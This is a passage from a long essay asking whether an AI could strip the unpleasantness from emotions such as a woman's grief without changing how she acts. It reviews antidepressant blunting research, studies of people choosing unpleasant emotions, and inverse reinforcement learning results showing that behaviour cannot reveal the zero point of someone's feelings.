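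*Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* describes patients who have less motivation as well as less intense emotions, and who feel indifferent to people and events that should matter to them. It cites a study of 316 patients in which 35% stopped treatment because of blunting. If Ana's AI had this effect on her, she might stop visiting the grave.

But depression can blunt feelings without any drug. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, describe blunting as common in depressed people. Two of the three work for Lundbeck, which sells antidepressants. If a patient being treated for depression feels nothing for her children, the cause may be the treatment, the illness or both. Studying healthy volunteers makes it easier to separate the drug's effects from those of the illness.

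Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 healthy people the SSRI escitalopram and 34 a placebo for about 26 days. The volunteers then took a long series of tests. In one, they had to learn by trial and error which option usually paid off, and to notice when the better option changed. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices. Leaving aside a term for the habit of repeating a choice, a standard model of this kind gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

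P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values the person has learned to expect from the two options, and β is their *reinforcement sensitivity*, which is how strongly those values guide their choices. Suppose A is better by 0.5. Someone with a β of 4 chooses A 88% of the time, while someone with a β of 2 chooses it only 73% of the time, although both know equally well that A is better.

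The volunteers on escitalopram had a lower β than those on placebo, but their learning rates did not differ. In a second task, they were also less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. The differences were small. In the second task, the drug group repeated its choice 81% of the time after one kind of reward, compared with 88% for the placebo group, and in the other three conditions the groups differed by about a percentage point or less. Memory, attention and moral judgement showed no significant change.

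As with the ideal decision-maker, Pearce's shift would not change any choice in this model. Blunting squeezes the values closer together, which has the same effect as lowering β and makes people less consistent in choosing what they know to be better. On this model, an AI has a reason to preserve the differences between Ana's feelings rather than just make them all milder.

But the trial doesn't show that a change in *feeling* altered the choices. The drug had no reliable effect on questionnaire answers, except those about sexual function. Langley and colleagues suggest that lower sensitivity may be what patients experience as blunting, but they did not test this in patients. A 2025 imaging study, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, probably drew on the same trial. Among its 64 volunteers, those taking the drug learned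 less from punishment. That would make sense if losses hurt them less, but Langley and colleagues found no difference in how fast people learned from punishment in their own task.

### When distress gets in the way

More distress doesn't always lead to more action, because it can also leave people tired, forgetful and irritable. If Ana lies awake until four every night, she may forget her nephew's appointment and snap at him when he calls. In *Friends, relatives, sanity, and health*, a survey of Americans, roughly a fifth or more said politics had made them lose sleep, feel tired or feel depressed, and 4% said they had considered suicide because of it. Between 10% and 25% reported regrets such as making bad decisions and neglecting other priorities. These are people's own explanations of their troubles, and some of them would have slept badly anyway.

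Distress can also turn into resignation. *A Nation Veering off Course* (2026) found that people who thought the political climate was getting worse felt less able to make a difference. It is unclear which causes which, since people who feel powerless may also take a darker view of the country. In *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement*, Walker, Son and colleagues (2026) followed 259 people and found that politics brought large swings of feeling rather than a lasting low mood, and that these swings predicted greater anxiety.

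Treating depression can increase what people do. Someone with severe depression may be unable to get out of bed, let alone look after a nephew. If an antidepressant lifts the depression, she may manage both, even if she also feels things less keenly. Langley and colleagues think SSRIs may restore normal function in depressed patients in ways that healthy volunteers don't need. Ford and colleagues also accept that strong negative emotion can lead to useless or violent action, and that reappraisal may help in those cases.

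So distress probably prompts action up to a point and then hinders it. Some worry gets people to open the letter from the bank, but too much makes them hide it in a drawer. If so, Ana might do more for her sister's son with her grief at −20 than at −40, but she would not necessarily do still more at zero.

### How much can blunt instruments show?

These findings are evidence against assuming that an AI could take away the hurt without changing how people behave. In some experiments, people who felt less guilt or outrage treated others less fairly or put up with unfair treatment. But the evidence is far too weak to show that behaviour *must* change when valence does. In the most direct test, Ford's pair of experiments, people felt better and intended to do just as much.

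None of the methods is precise enough to refute the idea of decoupling. Reappraisal changes beliefs, and SSRIs affect sexual function and probably pleasure along with distress. If people act less when one of these methods makes an emotion less unpleasant, that doesn't prove that action depends on the unpleasantness, because the method may have affected both separately. An AI that altered only valence might avoid the side effects of drugs and reappraisal.

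Someone who believes in decoupling could use that reply to dismiss any bad result, so they ought to say in advance what would change their mind. A fair test would lower the unpleasantness of people's worry or guilt, check that they still judged the danger or the wrong to be just as serious, and record what they did about it over several months. If they apologised less often and missed more appointments even though their judgements had not changed, the unpleasantness was probably part of what had made them act.

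Such a test would also have to cover both fixed habits, like Ana's Sunday visits, and unplanned acts, like calling back a nephew who sounded unhappy.

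## Do people want to be rid of unpleasant emotions?

People who try to weaken a feeling usually want to feel better. But some people play sad songs after a break-up, or work themselves up before ringing a landlord about the damp. If people sometimes choose to feel bad, an AI that removed the unpleasantness from their emotions might take away something they want, depending on why they choose those emotions.

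### How an emotion feels and what it brings

The psychologist Maya Tamir distinguishes two kinds of motive for having an emotion. *Hedonic* motives concern how the emotion feels at the time. *Instrumental* motives concern anything else it might bring, such as winning an argument, getting help from friends, understanding oneself or leading a meaningful life. In *What Do People Want to Feel and Why?*, she argues that people prefer a pleasant emotion when its immediate benefits matter more, but may prefer an unpleasant, useful one when the future benefits matter more.

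Tamir's instrumental motives include wanting an emotion for what it does and wanting it for what it means. If Ana wants her grief because it gets her to the cemetery, the AI takes nothing from her, since she will go anyway. But if she wants it because losing a sister ought to hurt, the AI removes the hurt she wants to feel.

### Anger before a confrontation

In *Hedonic and Instrumental Motives in Anger Regulation*, Tamir, Mitchell and Gross (2008) tested whether people would choose an unpleasant emotion that might help them. They told volunteers to expect either a violent computer game about killing enemies or a peaceful one about guiding a waitress as she served customers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Anger*, volunteers who expected the violent game were keener to listen to angry music or recall something that had made them angry. Anger helped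 players kill more enemies but did not make them better at serving customers.

The choice of angry music alone doesn't prove that the volunteers expected anger to help, because such music may simply seem to suit a shooting game. Later work makes it more likely that they did. In *Evidence for utilitarian motives in emotion regulation* (2013), people sought out anger before a negotiation when they expected it to be useful. In *Business or Pleasure?*, Tamir, Chiu and Gross found that people also see worry as useful for avoiding threats, even though they know it is unpleasant.

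Wanting anger at the right moment may even be a healthy sign. Tamir and Ford (2012) asked people how much anger and happiness they wanted, in general and in particular situations. People who wanted less anger in general had higher well-being, but so did people who wanted more anger when they had to confront somebody. This is a correlation, and people whose lives are going well may just be better at judging when anger will help.

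The volunteers in these experiments wanted to win, and nothing in the results suggests that they wanted the unpleasantness of anger. If Tamir had offered them the same determination without the unpleasant feeling, many would presumably have taken it. The experiments are evidence against an AI that makes everyone calm, but not against one that keeps anger's effects and removes only the unpleasantness.

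### Why do depressed people choose sad music?

Depressed people do not always avoid sadness, even though they already feel a lot of it. Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015) found this in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, which reports three experiments with students, about half of them depressed.

In the first experiment, 61 women looked at pictures and after each one chose whether to see it again or see a black screen. On average, the depressed women chose to see 5.4 of the 10 sad pictures again, compared with 3.6 for the others. In the second, 62% of the depressed women and 24% of the others chose to hear a sad piece of music in full rather than a happy or neutral one. In the third, students learned to use reappraisal to strengthen or weaken their reactions. The depressed students chose to strengthen their reaction to sad pictures 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the others.

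When Millgram and colleagues asked the women in the first experiment what they wanted to feel, the two groups looked more alike. On a scale from 1 to 7, the depressed women rated their wish for sadness at 2.1 on average and their wish for happiness at 6.4. The other women averaged 1.4 and 6.8. Depressed people may want a little more sadness than others do, but they still want happiness far more than sadness.

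Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, worried that this research implied that depressed people were partly to blame for their own misery. They repeated the music experiment with 76 women and found an even larger difference: 21 of the 38 depressed women chose sad music, compared with only 5 of the 38 others. When asked why, 13 of those 21 depressed women said the music was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only 3 gave a reason to do with negative emotion. The depressed women also reported less sadness after hearing their chosen piece than before, though the comparison is rough because they first rated their general mood and then rated how the music made them feel.

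Yoon and colleagues tested whether depressed people like sad music only because it is calm. They played pairs of film-music clips. When both clips were calm but one was sad and the other happy, the depressed women chose the sad one 43% of the time, compared with 20% for the other women. So something about the sadness, not just the calm, attracted them.

In *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, Arens and Stangier (2020) think that sadness helps depressed people feel like themselves. They gave the music task to 50 patients at a German clinic and 50 people who had never been depressed. About half of the patients chose sad music, compared with 32% of the others. Everyone then rated two possible reasons for their choice, that the music "made me feel good" and that it "made me feel like myself". Among those who had chosen sad music, patients tended to favour the second reason, while the others tended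 to favour the first.

Both explanations may be right. Yoon and colleagues let people answer in their own words, and few people would say unprompted that a song confirmed their sense of who they were. Arens and Stangier offered ready-made answers, neither of which mentioned calm. When asked about sadness in general, their patients agreed about as strongly that it could make them feel calm, good or alive (3.3 on average) as that it revealed or confirmed who they were (3.1). People who had never been depressed rated the first idea nearly the same (3.5) but the second much lower (1.8).

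The original task also included no calm, pleasant music. Mizrahi Lakan, Millgram and Tamir added some in *Desired Sadness, Happiness, Fear and Calmness in Depression*, and tested 36 depressed students and 36 others. Both groups, especially the depressed students, wanted calm most. But the depressed students still wanted sadness more than the other students did. Millgram, Mizrahi Lakan and colleagues have since studied how depressed people also turn away from pleasant feelings, in *Choosing to Avoid the Positive?* (2023).

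A depressed person who plays Barber's *Adagio for Strings* to calm down wants less unpleasantness and would probably welcome an AI that reduced it. Someone who plays it to feel like themselves might lose something if the AI made sadness painless. But people can want a feeling because it is familiar without endorsing it. A patient who feels most like herself when she is miserable may still wish that were not so.

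### Happiness and the emotions people want

Tamir has also asked whether people are happier when they feel the emotions they want to feel, even unpleasant ones. For *The secret to happiness* (2017), she, Shalom Schwartz, Shigehiro Oishi and Min Kim surveyed 2,324 students about the emotions they felt and those they wanted to feel. The students were in the United States, Brazil, China, Germany, Ghana, Israel, Poland and Singapore.

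The questions covered four groups of emotions: love, trust, empathy and the like; interest and excitement; calm and contentment; and anger, hatred and similar hostile emotions. Only the last group was unpleasant. The researchers measured happiness by both satisfaction with life and the absence of depressive symptoms (Bates, 2017, *Aristotle held that being happy is the same as living well*).

Most students wanted to feel pleasant emotions more, and unpleasant ones less, than they did. But about 11% wanted to feel less love and empathy, and about 10% wanted to feel more anger or hatred. Tamir's example is someone who reads about child abuse, feels no anger, and thinks they should. Students whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted were more satisfied and less depressed, and this also held among those who wanted to feel unpleasant emotions more than they did.

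One might suspect that the gap between felt and wanted emotions is just another measure of feeling bad, since angry people usually want to be less angry. The researchers therefore also took account of how much of each emotion people felt and wanted. A simple model of this kind is

W = a + bE + cD − g|D − E|

Here W is well-being, E is how much anger a student feels, D is how much they want to feel, and a, b, c and g are numbers estimated from the data. If g is positive, a gap between E and D in either direction goes with lower well-being.

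This model requires some students who want more anger than they feel and some who want less. If every student wanted less, |D − E| would equal E − D for all of them, and we couldn't separate the effect of the gap from the effects of feeling a lot of anger and wanting little of it. The result for anger therefore depends heavily on the 10% who wanted more, roughly 230 people, or about 29 per country if evenly spread. Psychology in Action's *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?* notes exceptions to the overall pattern in China and Ghana, but with so few of them in each country, it is hard to know whether such exceptions are real.

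Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds* notes that the study's design can't show causes and covers few kinds of emotion. The first limitation is serious because the link between happiness and having the emotions one wants could easily run the other way. People who are satisfied with their lives may also be satisfied with their feelings, and so report wanting whatever they already have. Depressed people may be dissatisfied with nearly everything, including how they feel. Either tendency would produce the same correlation even if getting the emotions one wants did nothing for happiness.

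The second limitation matters more for Ana, because the survey didn't ask about grief, guilt or fear. Wanting to be angrier about cruelty is also different from wanting to go on hurting for a sister, because anger might lead someone to act against the cruelty, while nothing can undo a death.

There is better evidence that people want emotions for what they mean. In *Desired emotions across cultures*, Tamir and her collaborators compared the values of 2,328 people, in eight samples, with the emotions they wanted. People who cared most about the welfare of others wanted more empathy and compassion, and people who cared most about power and success wanted more anger and pride. A preliminary experiment with 200 people suggested that values may partly cause these wishes. But even here, an emotion's meaning is hard to separate from its effects. A kind person may want compassion because it seems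 the right response to suffering, or because it will lead them to help.

### Where people mind feeling bad

How much people want to avoid unpleasant feelings may depend partly on their culture. If this desire were simply part of human nature, it should be about equally strong everywhere. The Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai studies *ideal affect*, the feelings people would like to have. According to her *affect valuation theory*, culture shapes ideal affect more than it shapes actual affect, the feelings people do have. Americans tend to value excitement, for instance, while people in some East Asian countries put more value on calm.

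Most of this work concerns pleasant feelings, but Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) studied unpleasant ones, in a setting close to Ana's. They found that Americans of European descent wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did. American sympathy cards had less negative and more positive content than German ones. When people imagined writing to an acquaintance whose father had died, the Americans were less comfortable dwelling on the loss than the Germans were. An AI that learned about grief mainly from Americans might therefore overestimate how much Ana would want to be rid of her grief if she were German.

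Age may matter too. *Striving to feel good* (2013), co-written by Tsai, describes a theory that younger adults are more willing to accept a drop in mood because it often serves long-term goals, such as gaining knowledge or independence, while older adults give more weight to feeling good now. In the study, older people preferred calm to excitement more clearly than younger people did, and their actual feelings were closer to the ones they wanted.

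Culture may also affect how people remember their feelings. Wirtz, Chiu and Diener discuss a comparison in which European Americans recalled spending more time in good moods than Asian Americans did, though the two groups' reports at the time had not differed. They suggest that Easterners and Westerners weigh good and bad feelings differently when judging what makes a good life. If so, someone who says sadness has been a valuable part of her life may be describing her culture's view of sadness as well as her own experience.

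Germans also want to avoid negative feelings, though less strongly, so none of this shows that anybody is indifferent to suffering. The differences do suggest that an AI shouldn't assume that the preferences of one country or age group are shared by all people.

### Would people take the drug?

Surveys about drugs come closer to Ana's choice, because they ask whether people would let somebody change how they feel. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve social, emotional and mental traits. People were much less willing to change traits they saw as central to who they were, such as feeling at ease in company, than traits like concentration. This reluctance doesn't seem to have been mainly moral, because people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want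 it legal but not more likely to want it for themselves.

The reluctance also depended on the wording. When an advertising slogan said the drug would enable people to be who they were, rather than enhance them, people became more interested in changing a central trait, and their preference for changing less central ones disappeared. The slogan may have addressed a real concern, so this shift need not mean that the original preference was shallow. People who fear that a drug will turn them into someone else have less reason to refuse it if they believe it won't. Ana might likewise refuse a drug that "improves" her grief but accept one that lets her remember her sister without falling apart.

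In *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011) asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, either as a soldier on a peacekeeping mission or as a restaurant manager walking home from work. Participants then said whether they should be able to have a drug such as propranolol, which may weaken bad memories if taken after a trauma, and whether they would want to take it. On the whole, they were against it. Americans who imagined being a soldier were more in favour of access than those who imagined being a civilian.

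People who refuse a drug that dampens memory may want to keep the memory rather than the distress, so their refusal is weaker evidence that people want to keep unpleasant emotions than it seems. Such a drug might take away facts a victim would need in court, or the caution that keeps them off a dangerous street. Ana's AI leaves her memories alone, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

The newest large survey helps to show what leads people to refuse a technology that would change them, although it is not about emotions. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) described a biological or implanted technology to 5,556 Americans and randomly varied its features, including whether its benefits were for appearance, health or productivity. About 53% said they would use it. Describing the same change as enhancement instead of restoration of lost function lowered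 that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did.

Immordino and colleagues also asked people who declined a health or productivity technology whether a bigger benefit would change their minds. About 28% of all the people given those scenarios would not use the technology however large the benefit. This refusal depended more on whether the technology was for enhancement (a difference of about 9 points) than on its side effects (3.5 points). People who refused often wrote about human nature and moral limits, and many of them seem to have objected to the kind of change rather than the size of the benefit.

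All three surveys asked people to imagine a choice, and most of them didn't have the problem in question. A student who isn't grieving can easily decline a drug for grief. People also tend to prefer what they are used to, which may explain some refusals. But someone in the worst week of mourning might agree to anything that promised relief, so her answer isn't obviously more reliable.

### From wants to values

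People might say they want to keep an unpleasant emotion for at least four reasons. They may want its effects, as the players of the violent game apparently did. They may think it is the right response to what has happened. It may be familiar or come with something pleasant, such as the calm people feel when listening to sad music. Or they may be making the best of something they can't avoid. Anyone who loves someone has to expect grief, so people would probably find reasons to value it whether or not those reasons were true. The popularity of such reasons is therefore only weak evidence for them.

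Existing studies mostly can't tell these reasons apart, because people could choose between emotions, such as anger and calm, but couldn't choose anger's effects without the feeling. A better experiment would offer the effects and the feeling separately. Hypnosis may make that possible, since hypnotic suggestion led Rainville's volunteers to find hot water less unpleasant without finding it less intense. Nobody knows whether a similar suggestion can make anger or sadness less unpleasant while leaving people's judgements and behaviour as they were, so researchers would have to show that first.

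Suppose the unpleasantness could be removed from anger. Researchers could recruit tenants who are about to confront a landlord over a withheld deposit and who say they want to be angry at the meeting. Each tenant could choose ordinary anger or anger without the unpleasantness, after seeing evidence that both work equally well. Tenants who want anger for its effects should have no objection to the painless kind, while those who think the landlord's behaviour deserves real anger should prefer the ordinary kind.

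The researchers could ask again once the landlord has paid and apologised, when anger can no longer achieve anything. Tenants who wanted it only for its effects should now prefer to feel calm. Any who still chose unpleasant anger in private would have to want it for another reason, such as its meaning or familiarity. To separate those two, the researchers could let everyone live with painless anger for several weeks and then offer the choice again. A preference based only on familiarity should weaken, although the experience might also change what people value.

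To test for rationalisation, the researchers would also need to tell a random half of the tenants, before offering any choice, that the suggestion works for almost everyone, and the other half that it almost never works. Both groups would then rate how much they value the unpleasantness of their anger. If the second group values it more, people are probably talking themselves into valuing what they can't escape. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who value it, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, around ten times as many as in most of the sad-music experiments.

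The same design could work for grief. Ana could choose how to feel on an evening when she has no grave to visit, no nephew to ring and no one to see her cry. If she kept the hurt, knowing that she could be rid of it and that it would help nobody, its usefulness couldn't explain her choice. Habit would also be an unlikely explanation if she made the same choice after several painless weeks.

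## Could an AI tell from behaviour how a life feels?

Researchers can ask people what they want to feel, but an AI looking after Ana would mostly have to go by what she does. It could see her catch the bus to the cemetery, ring her nephew and turn down a holiday. From these choices it might work out that she cares more about her sister's memory than about a week in Spain. It would find it much harder to tell whether her Sundays feel bad, neutral or good, and simple mathematics shows why.

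### Working backwards from choices

In *reinforcement learning*, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action. By trial and error it finds a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead observes someone's actions and looks for rewards that would make those actions sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a goal to pursue. Engineers have since used inferred rewards to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar places.

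*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of such methods in travel research, describes a common version. The program starts with assumed rewards, simulates a person who pursues them, and adjusts the rewards until the simulated behaviour matches the real behaviour on average. For Ana, it would stop when the simulated Ana went to the cemetery and rang her nephew as often as the real one.

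Most versions assume that people usually, but not always, pick the better option, as in the formula for the volunteers on escitalopram. In that formula, smaller rewards and lower sensitivity have the same effect. So if Ana's choices become more erratic, the AI can't tell whether outcomes now matter less to her or she is choosing more carelessly.

### The missing zero

The AI also can't tell how high or low all the rewards are. Suppose Ana receives a reward r at every step of a task that never ends, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is then

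V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Adding a constant c to every reward raises each policy's value by c(1 + γ + γ² + …). If S is the sum in brackets, everything after the first 1 is γS, so S = 1 + γS and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). Every policy gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the policy that was best before is still best.

With γ = 0.9, that factor is 10. Suppose Ana has two options, one with a reward of −2 per step and the other with −5. They are worth −20 and −50, so she chooses the first. Now an AI adds 10 to everything she feels, as in Pearce's shift. The rewards become 8 and 5 per step, and the options are worth 80 and 50, so she makes the same choice. An observer who sees only that choice can't tell whether every moment of her life feels bad or every moment feels good.

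This changes if Ana can leave the task and leaving is worth 0. Before the shift, her best option within the task is worth −20, so she leaves. After the shift, it is worth 80, so she stays.

Adding a constant to every reward can also change which option is best when choices affect how long the rewards last. Ignoring discounting, 10 steps at 3 are worth 30 and 20 steps at 1 are worth 20, so the shorter, more pleasant option is better. After adding 10 to each step, they are worth 130 and 220, so the longer option is better. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that adding a constant is harmless only when the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. Since smoking and wearing a seat belt can affect how long people live, even people's attitudes to them carry some information about where their zero is.

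### What quitting can reveal

Most quitting is not an exit in this sense. If Ana leaves her job, she goes on to another part of the same life, and a shift would raise her feelings there too. Her resignation shows that she expects to prefer something else to the job, but both might be miserable or both delightful.

Giving someone an exit also reveals the zero point only if we know what leaving is worth to them. Someone who gets 8 per step and would receive 100 on leaving behaves the same as someone who gets −2 per step and would receive nothing on leaving, because for both, leaving is worth 20 more than staying. The opposite mistake, judging a bad situation to be good because the person stays, is probably more common. A man whose marriage is worth −20 to him will stay if he expects divorce to be worth −30, and an AI that assumed leaving was worth 0 would wrongly conclude that he was happy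 in the marriage.

Death is the only complete exit from experience, but a person's choice to stay alive is a very poor guide to how their life feels. People stay alive because they fear dying, because others need them or because they think they ought to, whether or not they are enjoying themselves. Their choices about dreamless sleep are a better guide. If Ana often chooses to sleep through afternoons when she isn't tired and wouldn't miss anything, being awake then probably feels worse to her than feeling nothing.

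This makes it harder to suppose that Ana's behaviour stays the same. If her choices followed her feelings, before a shift she would sleep through the bad afternoons, and after it she would stay awake. All her behaviour can stay the same only if something other than how she feels determines whether she naps.

### Moving the hurt around

Adding a constant is one case of a more general result. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked how engineers could add rewards to speed up learning without changing what the learner ends up doing. In one well-known failure, a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

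Their solution is *potential-based shaping*. The engineer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long sequence, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, once discounted, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel the same way. Every plan's total reward from that starting point changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that unless we know more about the task, any other change may alter the best plan, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

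So an AI may be unable to tell from behaviour *when* something hurts, as well as how much. Say arriving at the grave gives Ana −3 and coming home gives her +1, because the visit is painful and leaving is a relief. With γ = 0.9, the round trip is worth −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1. If the grave is then given a potential of 5 and home a potential of 0, arriving becomes −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, and coming home becomes 1 − 5 = −4. The trip is still worth 1.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.1. This second Ana finds comfort at the grave and is sad to leave it, but she would do the same as the first Ana in any situation.

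Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of evidence leaves undetermined, even with unlimited data. If people choose noisily in the way most methods assume, their behaviour doesn't determine the potentials at all. A potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every situation produces the constant shift. Their definition sets the potential to 0 once a task has ended, so a constant shift alone becomes detectable when an exit is available. But it remains undetectable if the reward for leaving shifts by a matching amount, as with the 100 above.

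Comparisons between whole lives with the same starting point don't reveal the level either, because a shift raises every endless life equally. Comparisons between pieces of a life do, if the pieces can differ in length or one of them can be empty. For example, Ana's answer to "Would you rather have this hour or no hour at all?" indicates whether the hour falls above or below her zero. This works in theory, under Skalse and colleagues' assumption that people's answers follow the sum of their rewards, apart from random errors. Real people's answers also reflect errors in how they remember past episodes.

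### A pleasure that works like a loan

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan has proposed that the brain also does something like shaping when we like the taste of food (*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, 2022). On his account, the real worth of a meal is its nutrition, but the gut takes so long to assess it that it is hard to know which earlier action deserves the credit. A sweet taste gives an immediate guess, which the brain corrects later.

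He simulated an animal that sometimes finds food whose benefit arrives several steps later. The animal was slow to learn that the place where it found the food was worth visiting, but an accurate taste signal made it learn much faster. He then simulated three flavours. The value the animal assigned to a nutritious but unsweet food rose slowly to a high level, while the value of a very sweet but useless food rose quickly and then fell to zero. The third food was moderately sweet and moderately nutritious, and the animal learned its value quickly because its sweetness matched its benefit. He knows of no experiment that has tested exactly this, so the three learning curves are predictions.

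Dayan compares liking to a loan that the processes behind wanting have to repay. This would explain why the brain separates liking from wanting, and why people can like artificial sweeteners that provide no nourishment.

His examples are food and art, but suppose the hurt of grief is also an early guess, about how bad a loss will prove to be. Removing it would then leave Ana's settled habits unchanged, because she already knows what her sister meant to her. But she would be slower to learn new things, such as what happens to her nephew if nobody rings him for a month. An AI that watched her learn might then notice that the hurt was gone.

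Ana's behaviour might not change, though, if something else replaced the hurt. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner can do without shaping rewards if it starts with the right estimates of how good each action is. It then makes the same updates at every stage as a learner that gets those rewards, and for a broad class of policies nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. An AI could in principle give Ana the right expectations about her nephew instead of the pang. Dayan accepts the mathematics but thinks it describes animals poorly, since they have separate systems for taste and for learning. If so, someone who could look inside an animal might see a difference that doesn't show in its behaviour.

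### More data and simpler explanations

Watching Ana for longer wouldn't tell an AI the level of her feelings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the potentials remain undetermined "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a much wider range of situations and actions.

The AI can learn more if we assume that Ana's reward depends only on the situation she is in, not on what she does there. If her actions also affect what happens next in enough different ways, the AI can work out her reward except for an added constant, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. It could tell that the grave hurts more than the kitchen, but not whether the kitchen hurts. Watching her in many different endless tasks wouldn't reveal the constant either, because adding it to her reward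 wouldn't change how she should act in any of them.

Researchers often deal with this by choosing a zero themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends a method that fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in advance and measures the others against it. This is sensible for predicting what people will do, but setting the reward for staying at home to 0 doesn't show that staying at home feels neutral.

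Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more radical doubt. People make mistakes, so an AI has to infer both what they want and how they turn those wants into actions, which the paper calls their *planner*. Any set of rewards fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. For example, three explanations predict Ana's Sunday visits equally well. She may value the visits and act fairly sensibly. She may hate them and always do what she likes least. Or nothing may have any value for her, and she may simply be built to act this way.

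The usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work here. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, the perverse Ana is about as simple as the sensible one, because describing her takes only two extra minus signs. The Ana who values nothing is simpler still, since her program only has to list what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable mistake. We read one another fairly well because we share such assumptions, not because we have derived them from behaviour.

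In practice nobody seriously doubts that Ana prefers a warm bath to a scald. If we assume that people mostly pursue what they like, we can rule out the perverse explanation. We still can't infer the level, because Ana pursues what she likes both before and after the shift. Armstrong and Mindermann call added constants "unproblematic", since they don't change the order of a person's preferences. That is right for an AI that books Ana's taxi, but an AI that can change how her whole life feels needs the constant to distinguish a life at −2 from a life at 8.

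### Is a reward a feeling?

So behaviour doesn't determine the numbers in a model. It may not determine how Ana feels either, but that depends on how closely those numbers correspond to feelings. A chess program that receives a reward of −5 presumably isn't suffering. Campero collects 13 conditions that researchers have linked to felt pain and pleasure. Most require more than a reward, for example that the system represents itself or compares alternatives by how good they would feel.

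Some philosophers would deny that feelings could shift without any change in function. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagined building a robot that learns only from pleasure. If it enjoys looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured, and if it enjoys having just escaped injury, it will look for danger. We could instead raise all its feelings until none is negative, but Schubert suspects that the pain is still there if the injured robot still yells for help and behaves in every way as if it were suffering.

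The essay defends this on the basis of *functionalism*, the view that what a mental state does makes it the state it is. If functionalism is right, adding 10 to every number inside Ana while everything else works as before wouldn't make her feel any better. This doesn't rule out an AI helping her. As the essay points out, people with very different usual moods can all hold down jobs, and their brains presumably work differently. A functionalist can accept that Ana might feel better without a neighbour noticing anything odd, as long as something in her brain had changed.

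The brain also differs from these models in having separate systems for gain and harm. The essay gives the example of crickets, which use the chemical octopamine to signal reward when they learn from water, and dopamine to signal punishment when they learn from salt water. It suggests that having two systems saves energy. A single system would have to fire fairly fast at neutral moments to leave room for a drop when something painful happened, while two systems can stay nearly silent until something good or bad happens. This is speculation, but if it is right, the brain has a zero of its own, a state in which neither system is doing much. A computer model has no such state. Ana's behaviour might not reveal this zero, but a measurement of her brain might.

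### If only change is felt

Another difficulty is that feelings may track how things are changing more than how good they are. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, proposes an extreme version in which, roughly, feeling good is the body registering that it is moving away from death, and feeling bad is the body registering that it is moving towards it. On this view, someone whose condition holds steady feels about neutral, however good or bad that condition is. Other researchers have also tied feeling to the rate of progress towards a goal. A toothache that stays constant all night is a problem for any such theory, because it keeps hurting.

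Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, tested milder versions. In their study, 101 people repeatedly chose between two pictures that paid between −$5 and +$5. They saw what both pictures paid and regularly rated how they felt. The researchers compared three possible explanations for the ratings: the reward itself, how it differed from what people had expected, and how it differed from what the other picture paid.

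These make different predictions about a lasting shift. If the reward itself decides how people feel, a bonus of c at every step makes them feel better for good. If they compare it with the alternative, the bonus does nothing, because both options get it. If they compare it with their expectations, the bonus wears off. Suppose that at each step people adjust their expectations by a fraction α of the difference. After t steps, the part of the bonus that they still feel is

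c(1 − α)ᵗ

With c = 10 and α = 0.1, they feel the full 10 at first, 3.5 after ten steps and 1.2 after twenty. An AI could keep Ana feeling better only by raising her rewards repeatedly or by stopping her from getting used to them.

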